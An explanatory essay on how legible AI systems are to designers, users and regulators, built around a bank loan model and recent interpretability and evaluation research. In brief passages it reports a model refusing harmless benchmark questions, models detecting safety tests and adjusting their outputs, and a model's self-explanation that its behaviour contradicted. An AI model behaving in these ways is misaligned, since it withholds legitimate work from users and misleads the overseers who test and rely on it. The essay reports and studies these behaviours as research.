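# Legibility of AI systems: what designers, users and the systems themselves can know about them

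## The words, the people and the parts of an AI system

The legibility of an AI system is the extent to which a given person can learn what the system can do, where it fails and how it reaches its decisions. According to Mihály Héder of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, programmers in the 1980s built AI from data structures and explicit logic, and could inspect a program and follow how it worked. A machine-learning system instead derives its rules from examples. Its developers choose the general design, the learning method and the data, but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not usually choose the numerical values it learns, which determine how it solves its task. As a result, even its developers may be unable to say why it does what it does.

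### A refused loan

A bank might use such a system to decide on loans. This example comes from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2018), which sorts the people around a machine-learning system into six roles, and Zednik works it out in detail. The model has learned from data on past customers how likely people are to repay, given their income, age and home address. For each new applicant, it returns a number that estimates the risk of lending. The bank might refuse a loan to an applicant whose number is 0.794.

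The clerk at the counter types in the applicant's data and passes on the result. The clerk needs to know only a few exact details, such as that the date of birth is entered with the year first. A colleague in the back office makes the decision and has to know that a score of 0.794 means a high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against the loan. A regulator needs to find out whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. If it has, an engineer must remove that link, and so needs to know which variables inside the model encode it.

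A list of internal variables would be useless to the applicant, and the clerk's knowledge of date formats would not help the regulator. Zednik concludes that several of these people need to look at the incomes, birthplaces and repayments that the system's numbers stand for, and can understand the system without looking inside it. That works as long as the effect is visible from outside. A regulator can check for an effect of birthplace by changing it on a test application and watching the score, but this test will miss the effect if the model has picked up birthplace indirectly, from the home address.

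### Transparency, legibility and related terms

Transparency means that information about a system is available to a given party. Legibility means that the party can understand the system's capabilities, limitations or decision process from that information. Pilling, Akmal and colleagues (2021) observe in *Legible AI by Design* that many writers use the two words almost interchangeably. The paper uses transparency for how open the data and algorithms are to outside audit, and legibility for whether people who are not AI experts can understand the system. The term legibility is just as useful when discussing experts, since code may be legible to an engineer but not to a bank's other staff.

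A system can be transparent but illegible. If the bank published its full model, anyone could download every number in it, but Héder notes that people can easily examine each detail of a machine-learning model and still not understand the whole. Similarly, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), full access to a large model's internal numbers may not reveal what caused a particular output. This difference was central to a dispute in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how.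 The court suggested that it could help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

The behaviour of a secret system can still be legible to outsiders. Suppose the bank publishes nothing and turns down everyone who has changed jobs in the past year, but accepts nearly everyone else. Loan brokers would soon notice the pattern and could predict a client's outcome without seeing the code. They would understand the decision process less well, because a recent job change may only be correlated with whatever the model actually uses. In that case, the brokers' rule will fail for some unusual client.

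Opacity is the lack of transparency. The literature uses the word both for information that someone withholds and for information that is available but that a given party cannot grasp. Zednik borrows a definition from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations in science, under which a system is opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining it. Calling a system opaque is therefore incomplete without specifying to whom. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, agree that one system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a layperson, but they add that opacity also depends on the system itself. A deep neural network is harder for anybody to follow than a set of rules that a programmer wrote by hand.

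Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings and how far people can understand them. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. Explanations can draw on interpretability research, but many do not. Héder's example is a music service's note to a listener that others who played this song also liked the next one. An explanation may or may not describe what actually produced the output, a question researchers discuss as faithfulness.

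### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that earlier debate had tended to treat as one: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale of the computation. The distinction is still used because each source needs a different remedy.

Organisations keep their systems secret for two main reasons, according to *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post about Burrell's article on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Competitors who understood a system could copy it, and the people it ranks could game it. Both reasons apply to Google's search algorithm and to a bank's risk model, if the model is good. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor acting for the public. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly ruled that a company claiming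 trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much of it the customer may see. Outsiders can also try to reconstruct a secret system from its outputs, and Mann and colleagues cite such work on SCHUFA, the German credit score.

Philosophical Disquisitions calls secrecy the easiest of the three to fix, since people created it deliberately and can deliberately undo it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls it hard to solve, and in some cases not worth solving. The two judgments are compatible. Lawmakers know how to compel disclosure, but powerful interests oppose it, and some of the reasons for secrecy are good.

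Lack of skill is a different obstacle, and an unintended one. Even if the bank published its source code, most applicants could not read it. The usual proposals are to teach programming in schools, train journalists who can explain technical matters, and write explanations for particular audiences. Mann and colleagues add that laypeople can defer to experts, provided there are institutions they have reason to trust. Few people will learn statistics to contest a loan decision, so relying on experts, together with a plain explanation, is probably the realistic option for an applicant.

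The third source of opacity remains even when nothing is secret and the reader is competent. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "opacity as cognitive mismatch" because the mathematics, unlike human reasoning, works across a huge number of dimensions at once. A model may learn from billions of examples with thousands of properties each, and its rules change as it trains. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) divide the problem in two. A system is opaque in practice when an expert could understand any piece of the model but could never get through all the connections. The developers may also retrain it within weeks, before anyone has finished a review. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can say what its inner layers mean. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every model trained on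 a large dataset is opaque in both ways.

In 2016 Philosophical Disquisitions said the only way to deal with opacity of scale was to build systems that do not depend on such models. A bank can do that with a short table of points for income and past defaults, which will rank applicants tolerably well and whose sums anyone can check. A points table cannot hold a conversation or write software, so following this advice would mean doing without language models. Mann and colleagues list other approaches, including deliberately simplified accounts of a complex model and tools that match its internal patterns to concepts people already have. Much of interpretability research is an attempt to make those approaches work, and how well they can work is still unsettled.

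Mann and colleagues also extend Burrell's three sources of opacity to eight. One addition is lost knowledge, as when the last programmers who know an old language retire. Another is a lack of the time, money or computing power needed for an analysis. They suggest that anyone facing an opaque system first ask whether somebody is concealing it and, if not, whether the relevant experts understand it. If the experts do, the problem is the layperson's skills, knowledge or tools. If they do not, the problem is the system itself or the way experts depend on one another's work.

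All of this assumes that the system stays the same while people examine it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this no longer holds for the most capable models, citing research in which such models detected safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. Even an examiner with complete access may therefore not know what the model will do in ordinary use.

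### The parts of a language model system

The loan model is small by present standards. Many current AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A bank could use one to read applications and draft decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

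The training data are the examples the model learns from. Developers gather them from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. A large model trains on billions or trillions of examples. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node in the network affects others. The weights contain what the model has learned, but no one can simply look up a fact or a rule in them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input using those weights, so they differ from one loan application to the next even though the weights stay the same.

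Many models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. Models can also use tools, which are programs such as a search engine or the bank's customer database. The reasoning text can come in several blocks, and OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes models that can reason and produce visible text between calls to tools. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the business puts before the conversation, for example to draft a polite letter and never to mention the score.

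Who can see which part depends mostly on whether the developer has made the model open-weight, that is, has put the weights up for public download. The usual position is this:

| Part | Company that trains the model | Business that builds on it | End user | Reaches the model as input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Usually only a general description | Usually only a general description | No |
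| Weights | Yes | Only with an open-weight model | Only with an open-weight model | No |
| Activations | Yes, when it runs the model | Only if it runs an open-weight model itself | Only by running an open-weight model | No |
| Reasoning text | Yes | In full from open-weight models; otherwise often a summary or nothing | Whatever the business passes on | Yes, as the model writes it |
| System prompt | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes, as its author | Usually not | Yes |
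| Tools | Their descriptions and results, if it hosts the model | Yes | Sometimes a notice that a tool is running | Their descriptions and results |

The choice of supplier affects how much of a model's reasoning text a business can read. Anthropic says on a help page that businesses building on its Claude models never see the raw chain of thought. They receive a summary or no readable text, depending on a setting, along with an encrypted copy. Their software returns that copy with the next message, together with the system prompt and tools, so that the model has the whole context. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do return the raw text, but the company's hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A bank that wants to read the full reasoning text behind a refusal may therefore have to run an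 open-weight model. Either way, the bank designs the system, since it writes the prompt and picks the tools, but it is an outsider to the model at the centre.

### What there is to understand, and who has to understand it

Capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. A limitation is a condition under which the system fails or people should not rely on it, stated specifically enough to check. For example, "The assistant misreads income on handwritten forms" would count as a limitation, but "The assistant may make mistakes" is too vague. The decision process is how the system gets from an input to an output.

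Someone can know one of these without knowing the others. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of current systems as jagged, meaning that a system that answers graduate-level science questions may do noticeably worse in a language that barely appears in its training data. Zednik retells an old story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that was trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to detect the weather instead. Anyone who judged the network by its score on those photographs would have credited it with a capability that it lacked. Someone who knew its decision process could have predicted the limitation, which was that it would mistake an enemy tank in sunshine for a friendly one.

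Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles for people, and Héder describes a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, that divides humans into users, the general public and experts such as auditors and accident investigators. For most purposes, two groups are enough. Designers build, train or test a system, and users rely on its output without having built it. The bank's engineers are designers, and the clerk and the back office are users. The applicant does not rely on the score, but is no better placed than a user to understand the system and usually sees less of it. A regulator who tests the system does a designer's work, but one who only reads the bank's paperwork depends on what the designers chose to write down.

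Neither list includes the system itself, but there is a practical reason to count it as a third party. Designers are rarely present when a system fails, and users often cannot tell that it is failing. Suppose an applicant earns a whole year's income during one harvest, and the past records contain hardly anyone like that. The model will still return a score. The system can warn the clerk that this score is unreliable only if something in it represents the difference between the cases it handles well and those it does not. Designers can write warnings beforehand, but only for failures they foresaw. The representation need not be inside the model. A separate program that compares each application with the past records could provide it, and would then be part of the system.

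## How to tell whether someone understands an AI system

Understanding a bank's loan model can mean several things. An engineer may be able to follow its calculations. A back-office employee may be able to predict its scores without knowing how it calculates them. Either of them may or may not know when a score is wrong. People who have one of these abilities don't always have the others, so each ability needs its own test.

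### Creel's three forms of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a skilled person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Because Creel uses "transparency" to mean knowledge, her three forms are closer to legibility than to disclosure. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and considers only the kind that experts face.

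A short table of points for income and past defaults has all three forms of transparency. A neural network is a harder case, partly because it involves two algorithms. Its developers know the first, which adjusts the weights during training. The second is the product of that training and turns an application into a risk score, but no one can state it as rules. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency.

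A user can still gain a partial understanding of an AI system. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, feeds a model many slight variations of one case and fits a short weighted sum to the model's outputs. In Creel's example, a doctor learns that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu. The original model never computes this sum, so the list of symptoms would not help an engineer find a fault in the mechanism. But it gives the doctor a reason for this diagnosis, and a strange entry, such as a toe injury that counts towards short-sightedness, can expose a false correlation.

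A neural network is structurally transparent only in a limited sense. Anyone with the weights and an input can trace every neuron's response through to the output, at least for a smaller network, but the trace does not show how much each neuron contributed or why the network classifies correctly. Knowing the code is more useful to the people who maintain the software. Creel describes a programmer who calls a ready-made integration function that accepts her data and returns a number, but does not perform the calculation she expects. Only someone who knows how that function works will find the error.

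Run transparency is the easiest of the three to obtain for a network, at least for its operator, who can record the input, the software version and the machine. It reveals faults that neither the algorithm nor the code would show, such as data corrupted when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. Creel also counts knowledge of the training data as run transparency. When Google researchers generated images of what their network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, the pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. It is hard to tell which neurons to change, so the usual remedy is to add photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor and retrain.

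### Making "interpretable" testable

Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean, a problem Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton separated three properties the word can refer to, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by them. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

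Simulatability is the simplest to check, since one can give a person the model and a calculator and see whether they can work out its output. The result depends more on the model's size than its type. A linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, fails the test if it has thousands of inputs, while a compact neural network might pass. Decomposability can mislead. Lipton points out that when a linear model predicts flu, the weight it gives to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Someone who reads that weight by itself could conclude that vaccines cause flu. Lipton demanded that anyone who calls a model interpretable choose one definition and show that the model meets it. Anyone who offers explanations after the fact should state their purpose and give evidence that they achieve it.

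In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe three ways to collect evidence of understanding. The most direct is to have experts do the real task, for example to see whether loan officers catch more bad decisions when they have explanations. This is slow and expensive. A cheaper test gives laypeople a simplified task. The cheapest uses no people and measures a stand-in for understanding, such as how few branches a decision tree has. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept stand-ins mainly where tests with people have already shown that they reflect understanding.

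Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks have become standard. In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, as they described it, a person says how an input would have to change to get a different output. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale.

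### Forward simulation

The usual measure is the gain from an explanation, which is the share of new cases that people predict correctly with explanations minus the share they predict correctly without them. Suppose bank employees predict whether a model will accept each of 100 new applications. They get 62 right without explanations and 74 right after studying explanations of earlier decisions, so the gain is 12 percentage points.

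Suppose the model accepts 70 of these 100 applicants. Someone who answers "accept" every time then scores 70 without reading any applications. The employees scored lower than that at first, and only four points higher with explanations. They may have learned little more from the explanations than that the model accepts most people. Their four-point lead could also be luck, since a score of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 83%.

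A person can predict a model's answers well without understanding the model, either by guessing the majority answer or by knowing the subject. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who gives the correct answer will predict its output 90% of the time. To rule out the second strategy, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong. They also kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because many explanations give away the output. For a baseline, participants first studied the same examples without explanations. They had to make a prediction for every case, so that a method could not look good by covering only a few. Most of the five explanation methods showed no clear benefit. One exception was LIME on tables of personal data, where it added 11 percentage points to a baseline of 71% across forward and counterfactual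 tests combined. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports no gain, even for linear models, although participants could edit examples and watch the predictions change.

Tests on people are expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that this can undermine the test. They gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, without examples or explanations. The predictors still got more than 70% of the tested model's outputs right on several datasets. The tested model had got half of the cases wrong, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the predictors must have reproduced at least 40% of the tested model's mistakes, apparently because the same cases confused both models.

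One remedy is to replace the answers' names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label. It outscored every real method they compared it with, though it contained no information about how the model worked. They recommend including such a dummy whenever researchers hide the names. A high score from an AI predictor is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person, unless the study also reports the same predictor's score without the explanation.

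### Predicting the output on altered inputs

Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can learn from an explanation what the output depends on. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and the explanation is their short time in their current job. An employee then sees the same application with three more years in the job and predicts the model's decision. A faithful explanation should make this prediction more accurate.

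*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease. The altered inputs were mostly real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, four of them among the 18, predicted the answers for 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without the explanation. Without explanations, their predictions were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. Explanations raised this by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

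A gain of ten points means more when there is little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the share of cases that the predictors got wrong without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For one model, Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, so the explanations removed about 36% of the errors. The same formula gives 32% (12/38) for the bank employees, or 13% (4/30) if the baseline is the 70% accuracy of always guessing the majority answer.

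These averages include some explanations that misled the predictors. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

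The result also depends on how the researchers alter the inputs. A new question that is too far from the original tests something else. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. Asking next whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests whether the predictor knows how much the model would say a dollar bill weighs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of rewording yes/no questions, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds". Explanations helped both people and AI judges, but the gain varied with the type of change and with the judge. It was about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without explanations.

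The evidence is less favourable for open-ended prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two models' explanations did not help AI predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured on structured questions may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversation.

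A small gain from explanations can also mean that a model is already easier to predict without them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that made a model's behaviour conform to its own explanations. The accuracy of predictors who never saw the explanations then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanations to add. The final accuracy therefore matters as well as the gain when judging how legible a system is.

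### Calibration and discrimination

An employee who correctly predicts every score the system gives may still not know which scores are wrong. A system can help by reporting its confidence in each answer, if that confidence is informative. There are two ways to check whether it is, and a system can pass one and fail the other.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and weights the gap by the group's share of all answers. The sum is the calibration error. Suppose a system gives 100 answers:

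| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.09. All of it comes from high-confidence answers, which a busy user is least likely to check.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect system scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The system in the table scores about 0.58, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

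A system that gets 69 of 100 answers right could attach a confidence of 0.69 to every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, but its discrimination would be 0.5, and a user could not tell which answers to check. If it instead attached 0.3 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. The user could use the numbers to rank the answers, but not as the probability that each answer is right.

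Both measures apply equally to people. Hong and Roth asked their participants to rate how sure they were of each prediction, which makes it possible to see whether an explanation made them more accurate or only more confident. Good results on either measure may not hold for cases unlike those in the test. A loan model can have a low calibration error over thousands of salaried applicants and still make far too confident a prediction about someone whose yearly income comes from one harvest.

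### Trust based on a record of reliability

There is a serious case for trusting a system without looking inside it. People trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works, because it is usually right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea as process reliabilism, and *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends it to computers. Under Durán's computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from the system's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a community establishes that it is reliable.

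Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. An advocate of transparency would justify belief in that result by tracing how the program linked the drug to particular proteins. Durán would look at the way competent people specified, coded, used and maintained the system. Even Doshi-Velez and Kim, who want more interpretability, agree that some systems, such as those for postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, do not need to provide explanations. They say the reason may be that errors have no serious consequences or that long use has validated the system.

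Durán argues that an AI system can score highly on a test and still be unreliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still judges it unreliable, because developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Durán adds that inspecting the network might have made things worse, because a list of the facial features it used could have seemed to justify calling someone a criminal.

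New conditions are a problem for this view. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This was accurate, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the prediction would have become false despite the model's good record. A reliabilist can reply that a proper record includes medical expertise and trials under the intended conditions, and that a tester could find the problem from outside by adding asthma to a patient's file and watching the predicted risk fall. That is true, but the tester would have to think of asthma first, whereas a doctor reading a small enough model could notice the odd weight without looking for it.

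Rare failures pose a different problem, because a system's record is slow to reveal them, even when they are catastrophic. Even 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that for complex tasks nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. The reliabilist has a better answer here, since nobody can read through a large network either, and Durán's indicators include formal methods and expert scrutiny as well as test results. Outside checks can also catch errors that inspection has missed. Creel reports that cosmologists discovered previously unknown coding errors in two standard software packages by running the same calculation in both and comparing the results. However, they needed knowledge of the code to bring the packages into full agreement, because they had to check details such as the accuracy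 of the numerical integration.

The third difficulty is the duty to give reasons. A refused applicant gains nothing from hearing that the bank's model is usually right. Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if the explanation contains claims they can show to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they do. A reliabilist can reply that the theory is about when someone may believe an output, not what a bank owes its customers. The bank could also test the model from outside to find out how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested in the Austrian credit case. This reply is sound, but a model's good record can justify the bank's belief in a score and still leave the applicant without the explanation that the law requires.

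### What a requirement to understand must specify

If different people need to know different things, an instruction that "staff must understand the system" is too vague to follow or check. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose writing such demands as engineering requirements. An understanding requirement states who must understand what, for what purpose and, where a test is appropriate, what evidence would show that they do. It also states how deep the understanding must go, what help the person may use, how much time and money is available, and when to revise the requirement. The purpose may be to find faults, take part in a collective decision, work out one's own goals or satisfy curiosity. Zhu and colleagues have applied the idea only to two hypothetical cases, so there is no evidence yet that it improves anyone's understanding.

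They insist that a correct and verified output does not show that any human understands it, and that a person's confidence, or feeling that an explanation is clear, is not enough either. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) argues instead that no one can formalise understanding, so only a person's subjective sense of having understood can serve as evidence. Hase and Bansal's results count against relying on that sense, since their participants' ratings of an explanation did not appear to predict how much it helped them in counterfactual tests. Demichelis is more convincing in arguing that the people affected should take part in building and auditing systems, because they are often the best judges of what they need to know, even if testing them is a better way to find out whether they know it.

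The bank could require back-office employees to recognise the kinds of applicant for whom the score is unreliable, so that they can send those cases to a colleague for review. It could test this by giving them 50 past applications, some from people with seasonal incomes, and asking them to find the doubtful scores with the help of the manual. An applicant would need to understand the refusal well enough to contest it or apply again. The bank could test its refusal letter by asking a few people outside the bank to read it and say which facts counted against the applicant and which changes would have led to a loan.

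## How designers find out what a system can do and where it fails

Before the bank can check whether its employees recognise doubtful scores, its engineers have to find out which scores are doubtful. They cannot tell this from their own design, because a model learns its rules in training. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, and nobody specifies that it should be able to add large numbers or find a faulty clause in a contract. To find out whether it can, its developers mostly give it tasks and, to a lesser extent, inspect its internals.

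Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models were much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. The prompt did not change the weights, so a tester who asked only for the answer would have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at addition.

### An evaluation step by step

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets people compare models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and shows that a score depends on many choices.

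Testers first choose tasks that represent the ability they want to measure. For mathematics, McFadyen and colleagues used FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. For medicine, they used HealthBench, which scores a model's replies against criteria that doctors wrote. A high HealthBench score shows that a model gives the kind of answers doctors approve of, but not that it makes patients healthier.

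They then sampled the cases, taking up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and giving every model the same ones. FrontierMath supplied only 12.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers can improve the prompt, provide tools, allow more time or more tries, or train the model further on similar tasks. McFadyen and colleagues did no further training, but on three benchmarks they let the models run commands and Python code, use between 5 and 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, they also told the model after each submission how well it had done.

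Programs scored the mathematics and software tasks, and another language model graded the rest. On most benchmarks, a model got full credit if any of its submissions was correct. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a user without the answers cannot tell which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in attempts made without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

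Finally, testers should state how uncertain the score is. With 100 randomly chosen tasks, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. A model that solves 6 of 12 could have a true success rate from 25% to 75%, a range too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from a good one. Running each task five times, as McFadyen and colleagues did, shows how consistently a model solves those tasks, but 12 tasks are still a small sample of mathematics.

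### Why a score is a lower bound on ability

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. Its score is therefore a lower bound on how well it could do on the tested tasks with better elicitation, but not necessarily on the ability those tasks are meant to represent. The network that told friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather scored well without being able to recognise a tank, and a language model can score well on questions whose answers were in its training data.

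The size of the underestimate varies widely between tests and models. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on FrontierMath from the usual 1 million to 10 million, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by the same amount when the limit went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On HealthBench and two software benchmarks, raising the limit above the usual level added at most about one point. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the limit rose, so a test with a small, fixed limit can underestimate the newest models most.

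Some of the gain from repeated submissions comes from trial and error. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. The 25-point gain is relevant if the model will work where it can check its results, for example by running the code it writes. The 9-point gain is a better estimate for a bank's assistant that drafts a decision and gets no feedback, but even that assumes someone picks out the correct draft.

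Further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which further training often had this effect, so models built with similar amounts of computation performed very differently. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further after release. A developer who tests only the released version may underestimate what the model will be able to do after others train it.

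Published research often tests models that are well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and measured this gap using a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models trailed the best public model of the time by 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so many of the dates are estimates. In the 746 papers that do give a date and whose models have an index score, the gap was only 3.5 points.

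Poor reporting of settings is a clearer problem. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and around half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with stronger models, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. Still, a headline such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may rest on a small, outdated model without tools, and a hospital that relied on the headline could misjudge what the software its staff use can do.

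Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than they would in ordinary use.

### Testing for limitations

A tester can establish that a system has an ability by giving it 999 tries and finding one success. This method doesn't reveal the system's limitations, because finding those requires knowing how badly it can perform in ordinary conditions. Even one failure in many tries can make a system unsuitable for a job. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, and hide its floor, the simple things it cannot be relied on to do.

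Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept an initial question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the logic and the difficulty. Four people attempted each initial question without tools, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. After they removed ambiguous questions, 136 families of four related questions remained.

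They gave 18 models six tries at every question, without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% on this measure. Four of the 18 models show how the results differ:

| Model | Single try right | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 tries in a family right |
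|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. A bank wanting to automate a routine check would learn more from the last column than from the first.

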